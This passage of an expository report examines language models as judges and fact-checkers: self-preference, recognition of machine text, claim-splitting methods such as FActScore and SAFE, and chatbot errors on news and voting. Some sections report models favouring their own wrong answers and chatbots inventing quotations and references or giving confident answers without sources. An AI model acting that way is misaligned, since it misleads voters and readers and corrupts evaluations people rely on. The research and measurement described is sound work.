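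Without labels, people chose GPT-4's versions 55.3% of the time and the 13 models chose them 49.4% of the time. Because the models undervalued GPT-4's writing by about 6 points relative to people, their unlabeled choices are not themselves evidence of bias toward machine-written text. The evidence for that bias comes from other material, such as the product descriptions discussed earlier.

### When the judge can tell anyway

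A judge model may still recognize machine-written text after every label is removed. Desai and colleagues gave ten models more than 36,000 documents, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews, and asked who had written each one. The models had no web access and no examples of anyone's writing. Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, the same share as the Pangram 4.1 detector. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people, and Pangram flagged none.

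Models can often name the source of a text as well. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They did much worse on texts by models from eight other companies, where Fable 5.2 did best at 35%. They rarely named the exact version of a recent model.

Fable 5.2 also named the writer of 55% of some 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public. It did better with people whose writing it had probably seen more of in training. With stories, it named the author every time if they had more than 10,000 ratings on the book website Goodreads, but only 4% of the time if they had no profile there. The judge is therefore unlikely to identify most students, even if it can tell whether a person or a model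 wrote the essay.

Deleting the obvious clues does little to prevent this. When researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, Opus 5.5 changed no more of its verdicts than when they reran the same prompt, even though an early date was sometimes its stated reason for concluding that a text must be human. Having another model paraphrase the text helps to hide a human author, and cut Opus 5.5's success at naming Reddit users from 16.8% to 10.4%. But paraphrasing replaces the person's prose with a model's, so it doesn't help hide whether a model wrote the text.

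### Does the judge use what it recognises?

A judge that can identify the source when asked may still ignore it when scoring. The label experiments suggest that most judges in earlier studies did ignore it, because judges usually mark text down when it is labelled as AI-written, but blind judges have more often marked machine-written text up. Many of those judges probably couldn't recognise machine-written text reliably. In a smaller test by Desai and colleagues, GPT-4o was right about who had written the prose 55% of the time, when always answering "human" would have scored 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 75% and Fable 5.2 scored 94%.

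Newer judges might therefore start to penalise machine-written text even without a label. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports a result that fits this possibility. Human markers gave student and AI-written physics essays almost the same average mark (66.2 and 66.4), while models gave the AI-written ones lower marks. The models may have recognised the AI-written essays, or they may have marked them down for something the human markers didn't penalise.

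A correlation between recognising a text and preferring it can't show which causes the other. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 21 models on identifying their own writing and found that models tend to claim as their own whichever text they consider better, so preference can produce apparent recognition. When three models were trained to recognise their own text, however, they also began to prefer it more often, by a median of 25 percentage points in side-by-side comparisons. As with the similar training experiment on news summaries, this doesn't show that recognition caused the preference.

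Changing the text itself gives better evidence. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and give reasons. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's. In cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, the researchers replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges became less likely to recognise their own answers and to choose them. Lower quality was probably not the reason, because 30 human annotators saw no difference between the original and altered answers, and judges comparing two other models' answers reacted much less to the change.

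Recognition may not be the whole explanation, though. Mistral Small picked the right answer in 33.5% of these cases after the change, up from 26.8%. That was the largest gain among four judges the researchers added later, even though Mistral Small had identified its own answers only 8% of the time before the change. The synonyms may have worked partly by making the wording less familiar.

Mahbub and Feng then had the judge rewrite the competing answer in its own style. Both the judge's recognition of its own answers and its preference for its own wrong answers increased, although matching the styles should have made recognition harder. The researchers conclude that with no difference in style, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. A judge of essays might similarly favour the arguments it would have made.

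A similar experiment could test whether recognition causes machine-text bias. A third model would rewrite matched human and machine texts in one plain style, keeping every claim or event. People and the judge would rate the originals and the rewrites blind, and in separate requests the judge would classify each text's ideas as coming from a person or a model. People have to rate the rewrites too, because rewriting can change a text's quality. If the machine-text bias stayed the same although the judge could no longer tell the sources apart, recognition would not be the cause. If the bias shrank, the style would be the cause, but the judge might have used the style to identify the source or might have favored the style itself.

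Adding labels to the original texts would help distinguish between those two explanations. A judge that has already identified the source and scores accordingly should barely react to a correct label. The 14 models in the Queneau experiment reacted strongly, so their scores without labels did not already fully reflect the source. If neither correct nor false labels change the scores, the result doesn't show whether the judge ignores the source or discounts the false labels.

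The experiment would be hardest to run on the best models. Fable 5.2 identified human ideas behind AI-written prose in 99% of cases, so putting every text in the same style might not hide the source from it. Hiding the source would be easier with a weaker judge such as the open-weight Qwen3.8 27B, which identified them in 83% of cases, but its results might not apply to Fable 5.2.

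## Checking facts with a model, claim by claim

A model that rates a text's factuality from 1 to 5 without sources can only compare the text with what it learned in training, as GPT-4 did when it scored the factuality of its own encyclopaedia articles. A single score also doesn't show which statements are wrong. Automated fact-checkers instead split a text into claims and look for evidence on each one. They already do better than paid crowd workers on simple claims, but they do much worse when the evidence is hard to find or the claim is only implied.

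Memory is a poor substitute for sources. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, paid people to check AI-written biographies against Wikipedia, and then had ChatGPT judge the same claims. The table shows the share of claims that each accepted:

| Biographies by | People | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
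| Perplexity | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

When ChatGPT checked biographies from memory, it ranked its own first, although people found them less accurate than those by Perplexity, which searches the web. A model that gets a date wrong in its writing will probably repeat the mistake when it checks the text.

Newer models still check claims more accurately when they are given a source. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected claims from chatbots' answers to questions about misinformation on Japanese social media. Professional annotators used approved websites to label each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle. Models were scored by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the three verdicts equal weight. Random guessing scores about 0.31. Without a source, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored 0.60.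 With the passage that the annotators had relied on, they scored 0.77 and 0.75.

### From a text to a list of verdicts

Suppose a text reads: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and was its only winner that year." A fact-checking program would turn it into four claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | An encyclopaedia article | Supported |
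| Marie Curie was born in 1867. | The same article | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | The official list of winners | Supported |
| Marie Curie was the only winner of the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. | The list also names Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel | Refuted |

The first step is to split the text into claims, because one sentence can contain both true and false claims, as 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did in the biographies. A biography of 110 to 155 words contained 26 to 41 claims on average, depending on the system that wrote it.

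Next, a model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. Here "she" becomes "Marie Curie" and "that year" becomes "1903". *TriQua* (2026) tests for this by looking for unresolved pronouns, relative times and places, and comparisons. It also tests whether each claim still follows from the text, because adding context can change the claim's meaning. Judging claims in isolation matters most for weaker models. When Niwa and colleagues added the original question and answer to the prompt, one small Japanese model called 93% of claims supported, up from 54%, even though the prompt told it to judge only the claim.

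The program then searches for evidence, and a model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Often nothing in the evidence contradicts a false claim. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them, each in a particular sentence. For seven others, the only sign of an error was that Wikipedia did not mention something it would have included if it were true, such as an actress's part in *Cleopatra*.

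The last step is to combine the verdicts into a FActScore, which is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. The text about Curie scores 3/4, or 0.75. Every claim counts equally, whether it concerns a birthplace or a lethal dose. If a single false claim makes a text unacceptable, the program can use the lowest claim score instead of the average.

### FActScore and SAFE

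The automated version of FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a model whether each claim is true. For each of the three systems, Min and colleagues found a version whose total came within two points of the human total, but no single version was best for all three. A total can be accurate even when some individual judgments are wrong, because wrongly accepted claims cancel out wrongly rejected ones. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a small open model did, but its totals were often less accurate because it mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, so fewer of its errors canceled out.

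SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) extended the method from Wikipedia to the web. In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a model write Google queries for each claim, read the returned snippets, and search again if needed.

They also changed the way of combining the verdicts. FActScore rewards saying little, since a text with one true claim and nothing else scores 1.00. Their measure, F1@K, also counts how much correct information the text contains. If S claims are supported, N are not, and a reader would want K supported claims, then

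precision = S / (S + N)

recall = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the score is 0 if no claim is supported. Suppose a text has 18 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones, and K is 30. Precision is 18/20, or 0.90, and recall is 18/30, or 0.60. The score is 2 × 0.90 × 0.60 / 1.50, or 0.72.

The score depends a good deal on K. The same text scores 0.72 with K at 30 and 0.95 with K at 18. F1@K can also be higher for a text with more errors. With K at 30, a longer text with 45 supported claims and 15 unsupported ones scores 0.86. For a news article or a medical leaflet, a developer should therefore also report the number of unsupported claims.

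Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's labels with the human labels from FActScore on about 16,000 claims. The labels matched 72% of the time. The researchers looked up the answers to 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76 and the annotators in 19. If those 100 were typical, SAFE was 16 percentage points more accurate than the annotators over all the claims (0.28 × (0.76 − 0.19)). SAFE cost $0.19 per text, compared with $4 for the annotators.

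Wei and colleagues first called this performance superhuman. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that beating crowd workers is not the same as beating professional fact-checkers. The annotators were freelancers paid $15–25 an hour. They also judged only whether English Wikipedia supported a claim, while SAFE could search the whole web. An annotator who correctly reported that Wikipedia did not support a true claim could therefore count as wrong. SAFE cost less than the annotators and judged the truth of claims more accurately, but it may not have been better at the task they were given.

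### Where the errors arise

Errors in splitting a text into claims are fairly rare. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims against the original texts and found one factual error and 13 claims that needed more context. *VetScore* (2026) reports splitting problems in 11 of 120 passages from answers to veterinary questions. Correcting them changed the scores by only 0.006 on average.

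A few splitting errors are hard to spot because the model silently corrects the text. If the text about Curie had given her birth year as 1876, the model might have written the correct year, 1867, in the claim. The program would then find support for a claim that was not in the text. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes this kind of error but does not measure its effect on final scores. A model can also leave several parts together in one claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that checkers accepted such claims when the evidence supported only some of the parts. *SoK* (2026), a review, describes the evidence that splitting improves accuracy as mixed, because the extra step adds errors of its own.

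Poor evidence causes more errors. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested nine systems on four collections of claims. Replacing the evidence the systems had found with the correct evidence raised accuracy by 14–22 points. Bad evidence can even be worse than none. On climate claims from social media, a small trained model that read only the claim was right 62% of the time, more often than any system that used evidence. It may have done well partly because certain wording happened to go with certain verdicts in that collection.

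Strong models also lose accuracy even when given the right page. In the Japanese study, GPT-5.1's score fell from 0.77 with the decisive passage alone to 0.70 with a longer extract from the same page. It stayed at 0.70 when the model had to choose among extracts from up to ten pages. The right page was always among them, so this result doesn't measure how well GPT-5.1 searches.

An average over all claims can hide the most important errors. All six models in that study were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supplementary ones. Sonnet 5, the most accurate overall at 75%, was right on 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the supplementary claims. A developer should report accuracy separately for the two kinds of claims.

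Professional fact-checking methods make AI agents slightly more accurate. Chen and He (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, gave agents the published guidelines of the news agency AFP's fact-checkers, and accuracy rose by 2.2–4.8 points. The agents also searched in a more targeted way and examined the evidence more closely.

### Checking against a document or against the web

Some checks compare a text with one supplied document, such as a summary with the article it summarises. The model only checks whether the document supports each claim, so a false claim can pass if the document contains the same error. These checks are useful because models still add unsupported material even when they have the source. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard from October 2026 on which the newest models from four leading companies had error rates of 6.5–19.2% when summarising documents.

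Models check facts well when the document is short and the claims are explicit. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to compare sentences from news summaries with the original articles. The model's labels matched human labels for 94% of 880 sentences. On a subsample of 269 sentences, two people agreed on 87% before resolving their disagreements.

The same model did far worse on peer reviews. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 a research paper and a reviewer's comment on it, and had it estimate how likely the comment was to be factually correct. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect comment, GPT-5.5 gave the incorrect one the lower estimate only 63–68% of the time, depending on the field. Guessing would give 50%. The papers were long, and many comments only implied their claims. For example, "Did the authors test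 other models?" implies that the paper reports no such test.

Making those claims explicit helped a cheaper checker. On reviews of language-technology papers, a small model called Jev scored 50%, no better than guessing. It scored 63% when GPT-5.5, without seeing the paper, first rewrote each comment as separate statements for Jev to check. GPT-5.5 alone also scored 63%, but cost about twice as much. Splitting therefore seems most useful when claims are hard to separate and the checker is weak.

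Checking against the open web is harder, because the program has to find the evidence and decide which sources to trust. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested this on reports that AI research agents had written about specialist topics. Their checker, which reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them, judged 87% of claims correctly with GPT-5 and 83% with the older GPT-4.1. SAFE's method, also with GPT-4.1, judged 56% correctly. SAFE's published figures imply that about 61% of the claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have been more accurate. SAFE rejected most of the true claims, probably because a search snippet seldom contains enough to confirm a technical statement.

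The 87% may be somewhat too high. Experts had revised the benchmark's answers after reading arguments from earlier runs of the same checker, so its mistakes could have ended up in the answer key. With GPT-4.1, the checker did about as well on two outside collections, agreeing with the existing labels 85% and 82% of the time. The researchers estimate that its true accuracy there was 93–95%, because many of the disagreements came from faulty or ambiguous labels.

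Chatbots with search also do well on recent news. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reports. The best were right more than 90% of the time when the questions were multiple choice, which is easier than checking a free-standing claim because the right answer is among the options. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of false stories spread by foreign states, in which chatbots did better than ordinary search engines and the AI summaries above search results did worse.

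### How models compare with people

Language models now judge simple biographical claims better than paid crowd workers do, at a small fraction of the cost. They also match graduate students on these claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), OpenAI's small gpt-5-nano agreed with one student on 76.5% of 200 claims and with another on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. The difference is too small to show that the model was better.

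Models can beat specialists who work without help, at least on claims with planted errors. Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers among those that PhD-level specialists were checking in their own fields. The specialists judged only 60.8% of them correctly. The first AI agent to check the same claims judged about 73% correctly, according to the paper's breakdown of the verdicts. But 120 of the 143 claims contained planted errors, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 84%. The result shows that specialists overlook errors in long technical reports, but a checker that is quicker to reject claims has an advantage on such a test, whether or not it understands the subject better.

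People and models did best together. When the specialists had been wrong and the first agent right, they adopted its verdict 80% of the time after reading it and the agent's reasons. When they had been right and the agent wrong, they kept their own verdict 83% of the time. Their accuracy rose to about 80% in that round and to 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger agents. On the 11% of claims that both the specialist and the first agent got wrong, the specialist never corrected the error.

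On social media, readers have preferred a model's fact-checks to volunteers'. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran a program that wrote 1,614 notes for Community Notes, which lets X users add context to misleading posts. Politically moderate raters scored its notes about 10 points higher than human volunteers' notes on a 0 to 100 helpfulness scale, though helpful notes are not necessarily accurate. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger political leanings. X labelled the program's notes as AI-written, so the preference did not come from mistaking them for human work. Volunteers can also be a demanding standard, as *CoVer* (2026) cites research in which community fact-checking was about as accurate as experts' judgements.

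The evidence on professional fact-checkers is weaker because most studies use their verdicts as the answer key, so a model can at best match them. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Standard models answering from memory had macro-F1 scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim, so it was often finding a professional's verdict rather than reaching its own.

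The best scores in that study, around 0.90, came from models that received summaries of PolitiFact articles. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models can reach the right verdict when they have good evidence. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the first three results 96% of the time, so a model could score well by copying the verdict. A fairer test would remove the verdicts and block fact-checking sites, or use claims that professionals have investigated but not yet published.

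Newer models may be too suspicious of true political claims. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini rated how misleading claims were, from 0 to 1. Claims that PolitiFact called false averaged 0.92, but those it called true still averaged 0.66. The true group had only 67 claims, but that is enough to show that their scores were far too high. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested recent chatbots on false stories and found that they repeated misinformation about wars and AI-generated images. It considers chatbots a possible starting point for research, but not a replacement for fact-checkers.

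No study described above gave current models and professional fact-checkers the same new claims and scored both against an independent answer, so we don't yet know whether current models check facts better than professionals do.

### Does it matter who wrote the claim?

A checker might be less accurate on machine-written text because false claims in it are often fluent and plausible. *Beyond Belief* (2026) found that models separated true from false much less clearly when the falsehoods were machine-written than when they came from archives of fact-checked claims. On the archived claims, the credibility scores of true and false items differed by 2.1 to 2.4 points for every model tested. On the machine-written material, this difference was 1.80 points smaller for one model and 1.48 points smaller for another. But the two collections also differed in format, source and how easy the claims were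 to verify, so the result doesn't show that machine authorship made the falsehoods harder to detect.

Tests on people have a similar problem. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly judged 75.1% of false AI-written items and 65.8% of true ones, but these figures include no human-written items for comparison. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) points out that many experiments ask only whether an item is "real or fake", which confuses who wrote it with whether it is true, since a machine's accurate paraphrase of a news story is machine-written and true. The clearest difference so far is in cost. In *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), checking machine-written misinformation with an AI agent cost 3 to 169 times as much as producing it.

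Comparisons of accuracy in human and machine writing can also favour one source from the start. Min and colleagues found that biographies by each of 12 language models were substantially less factual than human-written ones. But the human biographies were bound to do well, because they came from DBpedia, which takes its content from Wikipedia, and the program checked them against Wikipedia. Min and colleagues also warn that their method may not suit human writing that misleads by implication, since each claim in such a text can be true.

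Even a checker that treats both sources alike can distort the comparison. Suppose it accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, whoever wrote them. If 95% of the claims in human texts are true, it accepts 87% of them (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30). If 60% of the claims in machine texts are true, it accepts 66%. The checker's source gap is therefore −21 points, while the real gap is −35. Measured against people who check every claim correctly, it has a machine-text bias of +14 points without any preference for machine writing. Its errors shrink every difference between the sources to 60% of its true size, because its acceptance rate is 60 points higher for true claims than for false ones.

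A developer can test whether a checker also treats the sources differently by having people verify a few hundred claims from human and machine texts on the same topics, then comparing how often the checker accepts true claims from each source and, separately, how often it accepts false ones. Overall accuracy won't answer the question, because it can differ even when the checker treats both sources the same way. The imaginary checker would be right on 89% of the human claims and 82% of the machine claims only because the machine texts contain more false claims.

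## Facts that a person still has to check

A program that checks claims one at a time can approve every sentence of a misleading text. Gao and colleagues found an example in GPT-4's encyclopaedia-style article on knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". GPT-4 began the history of the idea with Google in 2012. The human-written article began with semantic networks in 1960, then covered the Semantic Web in 2001, and mentioned Google only as the company that popularised the term.

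GPT-4's version would probably pass a claim-by-claim check:

| Claim in GPT-4's history | Likely evidence | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Google debuted the Knowledge Graph in 2012. | Google's announcement | Supported |
| Google introduced it to improve its search engine. | The same announcement | Supported |
| Machine learning played a significant role in its development. | Technical articles | Supported |

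The text would score 3/3, but its readers would conclude that Google had the idea first. The verdict on the first claim depends on how the program interprets "Knowledge Graph". The claim is true of Google's product but false of the general idea, and a search for the name with "Google" and "2012" will mostly find pages about the product.

The error in GPT-4's history of decision trees, a method of classifying data, is easier to catch. GPT-4 wrote that Ross Quinlan first introduced them in the 1980s, but the human article lists a regression tree from 1963 and a publication from 1966. Gao and colleagues count both histories as incomplete, but the one on decision trees contains a false claim that a program could refute if it had the right source to check against.

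Better tools will solve some of these problems, but not those where no document contains the answer or where someone has to decide what readers need to know.

### What the text leaves out

Missing information was the most common fault that experts found in GPT-4's articles, ahead of wordiness and wrong facts. An omission may do little harm in an encyclopaedia, but in advice on voting it can cause someone to lose their vote.

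*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six chatbots in June 2026 on practical questions about voting in ten US states. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were right on the main point but left out something useful, such as a deadline, and about 12% were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete, and most of the drop came from omissions. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, so the chatbots might do better nationwide.

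Answers about Utah's voting rules show how an omission can mislead. The state asks people who vote by mail to write a four-digit identification number on the ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those nine mentioned the signature check. The other five could lead a voter who forgot the number to assume that their ballot was void.

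De la Fuente and colleagues could find such omissions because they had first listed everything a complete answer to each question should contain. A program can then compare a text with that list. The F1@K score described earlier can't replace the list, because it counts the correct facts in a text without measuring their importance. A model can draft the list, but it may leave out the same things as the model that wrote the text. Deciding what a particular reader needs is also a choice about the purpose of the text, so better models would not fully remove this limit.

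### True statements that mislead

A text can include the relevant facts and still give the wrong impression of them. ChatGPT told a Belgian broadcaster that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. According to the source it cited, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. A careful program could catch the error in the word "analysed". But if ChatGPT had written that researchers recorded 219 events and found an effect in 25, the statement would have been accurate but just as misleading.

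*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in May and June 2025. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

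The headline figure combines four assistants with very different results. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, while the other three averaged about 34%. The journalists didn't rate any human-written answers for comparison, and they were judging how other companies used their employers' work. The assistants were also improving. In the BBC's part of the tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months.

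The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). In a newer study, Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. That is higher than the EBU's 20% for accuracy problems, but the studies used different questions and criteria, so we can't conclude from them that chatbots have got worse.

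An answer can also give the wrong emphasis by leaving something out. Copilot based an answer about Chinese exports on an article about a radio debate, but reported only one of the two opposing views. A program with the article could detect that a speaker was missing, but deciding how much space each view deserves takes judgement, even with better search. A person has to read the whole text, because the fault may not be in any one claim.

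### Sources that share a mistake

ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling Donald Trump's tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the Canadian journalist who reviewed the answer thought those reports were the likely source of the mistake. A program that checked the quote against news coverage would find several outlets that appeared to confirm it.

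Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if they are independent. Suppose each of three outlets gets a quotation wrong 5% of the time. If they work independently, all three will be wrong about once in 8,000 cases (0.05³). If they all copy one agency report, all three will be wrong once in 20. Programs could be much better than they are now at tracing reports back to a speech or transcript, at least when the original is online. When it isn't, a person has to ask the speaker or someone who was there.

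Other sources are unsuitable. In the EBU study, Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article to report that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Perplexity used a satirical column as evidence of why people dislike Tesla. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech website that the Czech army's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. A program could avoid all three errors by checking dates, recognising satire and using a list of unreliable sites.

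Citing official sources does not guarantee a good answer. In the voting study, government sites made up 95% of the citations from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38% of those from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the two models gave accurate and complete answers in English at similar rates (89% and 84%).

Chatbots handle well-known propaganda fairly well. In the NPR test, they debunked false stories from foreign states about three quarters of the time. De la Fuente and colleagues found that chatbots refuted about nine in ten false or misleading claims about elections. The researchers warn that this success may depend on earlier fact-checks by journalists, so it may not extend to a new local rumour that nobody has investigated.

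### Recent and local facts

Local rules often change with little publicity. If officials can't match the signature of someone who voted by mail, Arizona gives the voter time after the election to confirm it. The limit used to be five business days, but for 2026 it is five calendar days. Every chatbot except Gemini gave the old limit at least once. For the election on Tuesday, November 3, the deadline was Sunday, November 8, but the old rule would have put it on Tuesday, November 10, so a voter who relied on the old rule could have been two days late.

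Similar errors appeared in Pennsylvania. All six chatbots missed a 2025 court ruling in at least one language and wrongly advised that a missing or incorrect date alone could invalidate a mail ballot.

Shortly before the November election, NPR reported on a study of seven chatbots and AI search tools by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter (Bot Mutiny, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*, 2026). Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Anthropic, Claude's developer, responded that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface.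 The nonprofit said it had compared this interface with the website and found similar results.

These are mostly limits of present tools, since the rules are public. Comparing models helps identify the cause. In Ohio, the share of accurate and complete answers ranged from 30% to 83%, so the information was available to a model that searched well. In Arizona, no model exceeded 70% and the range was only 23 points, which de la Fuente and colleagues attribute to a shortage of easy-to-find current information. Election offices could help by removing old pages from their websites.

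Better search can't help before anyone has published the information. In the first hours after an earthquake, for example, nobody knows the death toll, and a program can only report that the figure is uncertain. Uneven press coverage is also a problem in local elections. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI tools were becoming more accurate, but probably favoured candidates who were more vocal in the local press. Voters may have to ask quieter candidates directly for their views.

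### Facts that no document contains

When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Perplexity also named five of his children without giving a source. The Canadian journalist who reviewed the answer pointed out that there is no public information about Putin's family, only rumour and speculation. A search can find pages that repeat the names, but none that shows whether they are correct.

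Any program that works only from documents has this limit, however capable it is. Sometimes only the people involved know why a company dismissed an employee, or whether a witness stands by an earlier statement. An AI agent can email or call them, but a person still has to answer, and someone has to judge whether that person knows and is telling the truth.

A program can at least detect that it has no good source, but the assistants in the EBU study declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. One BBC reviewer complained that Gemini filled gaps with explanation when a good journalist would have explained the limits of what was known. A fact-checking program should have a separate verdict for claims that no available document can settle, so that a person knows which ones to ask about.

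### Quotations and references that look real

Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham included three invented or altered quotations. In one, the union leader Sharon Graham was quoted as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000". In the BBC article that Perplexity cited, she said they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts of up to £8,000". A program that compares meanings would accept the altered quotation because the two versions mean nearly the same thing, even though the quoted words weren't Graham's.

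Comparing the exact words with the cited article would have caught this error, so it reflects a limit of tools that is easy to fix. It is harder to show that a quotation is invented. Perplexity also quoted a council spokesperson, and the BBC could not find the words in the cited article or anywhere else. Spokespeople sometimes make statements that are never published, so only the council could confirm whether the quotation was real.

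Invented references are a similar problem in academic writing. Some are to papers that don't exist, while others give false details for real ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, describes a reference with a real title and the correct conference but entirely wrong authors. The people named were all prominent in the field, so the reference would look plausible to a specialist. The researchers confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers, and at the largest conference the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

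Programs can look references up in databases, but they make many mistakes. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand:

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
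| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but flagged half of the sound ones. These false alarms would be a bigger burden in ordinary papers, where faults are much rarer than in this test. One study that Badalova and Mayr review estimates that 0.27% of references in a large biomedical archive in 2025 were invented. Among 1,000 references at that rate, RefChecker would flag about three invented ones and roughly 500 sound ones. The test covered only three documents, so its false-alarm rate may not be typical. Even so, a flag from one of these tools justifies looking up the reference but is not enough to accuse an author.

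Tools that read references more accurately and search larger databases should reduce the false alarms. But even a perfect lookup would show only that a paper exists. Someone or something still has to read the paper to check whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

### People miss errors too

Human reviewers and editors had missed nearly all of these invented references. A study in *The Lancet*, also summarised by Badalova and Mayr, found an invented reference in one biomedical paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. Models may not have produced all of them, since people also fabricate references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references from 2024 and 2025 at three conferences on language technology, where authors and reviewers might be expected to know that models invent sources. Reviewers rarely look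 up every reference, and a program could help them a great deal with this.

People may also rely on a model without checking it. In a BBC survey that the EBU report cites, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links it provides. Neither figure shows that users accept false answers, but users who don't open the links can't use them to catch errors.

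The experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which specialists checked claims before and after seeing an AI agent's verdicts, gives a more direct measure of over-trust. The published rates imply roughly this breakdown:

| First verdicts | Share of claims | What the specialists did next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45% | Nothing to correct |
| Only the agent right | 28% | Adopted the right verdict on 23% of all claims |
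| Only the specialist right | 16% | Gave up the right verdict on 3% of all claims |
| Both wrong | 11% | Corrected none |

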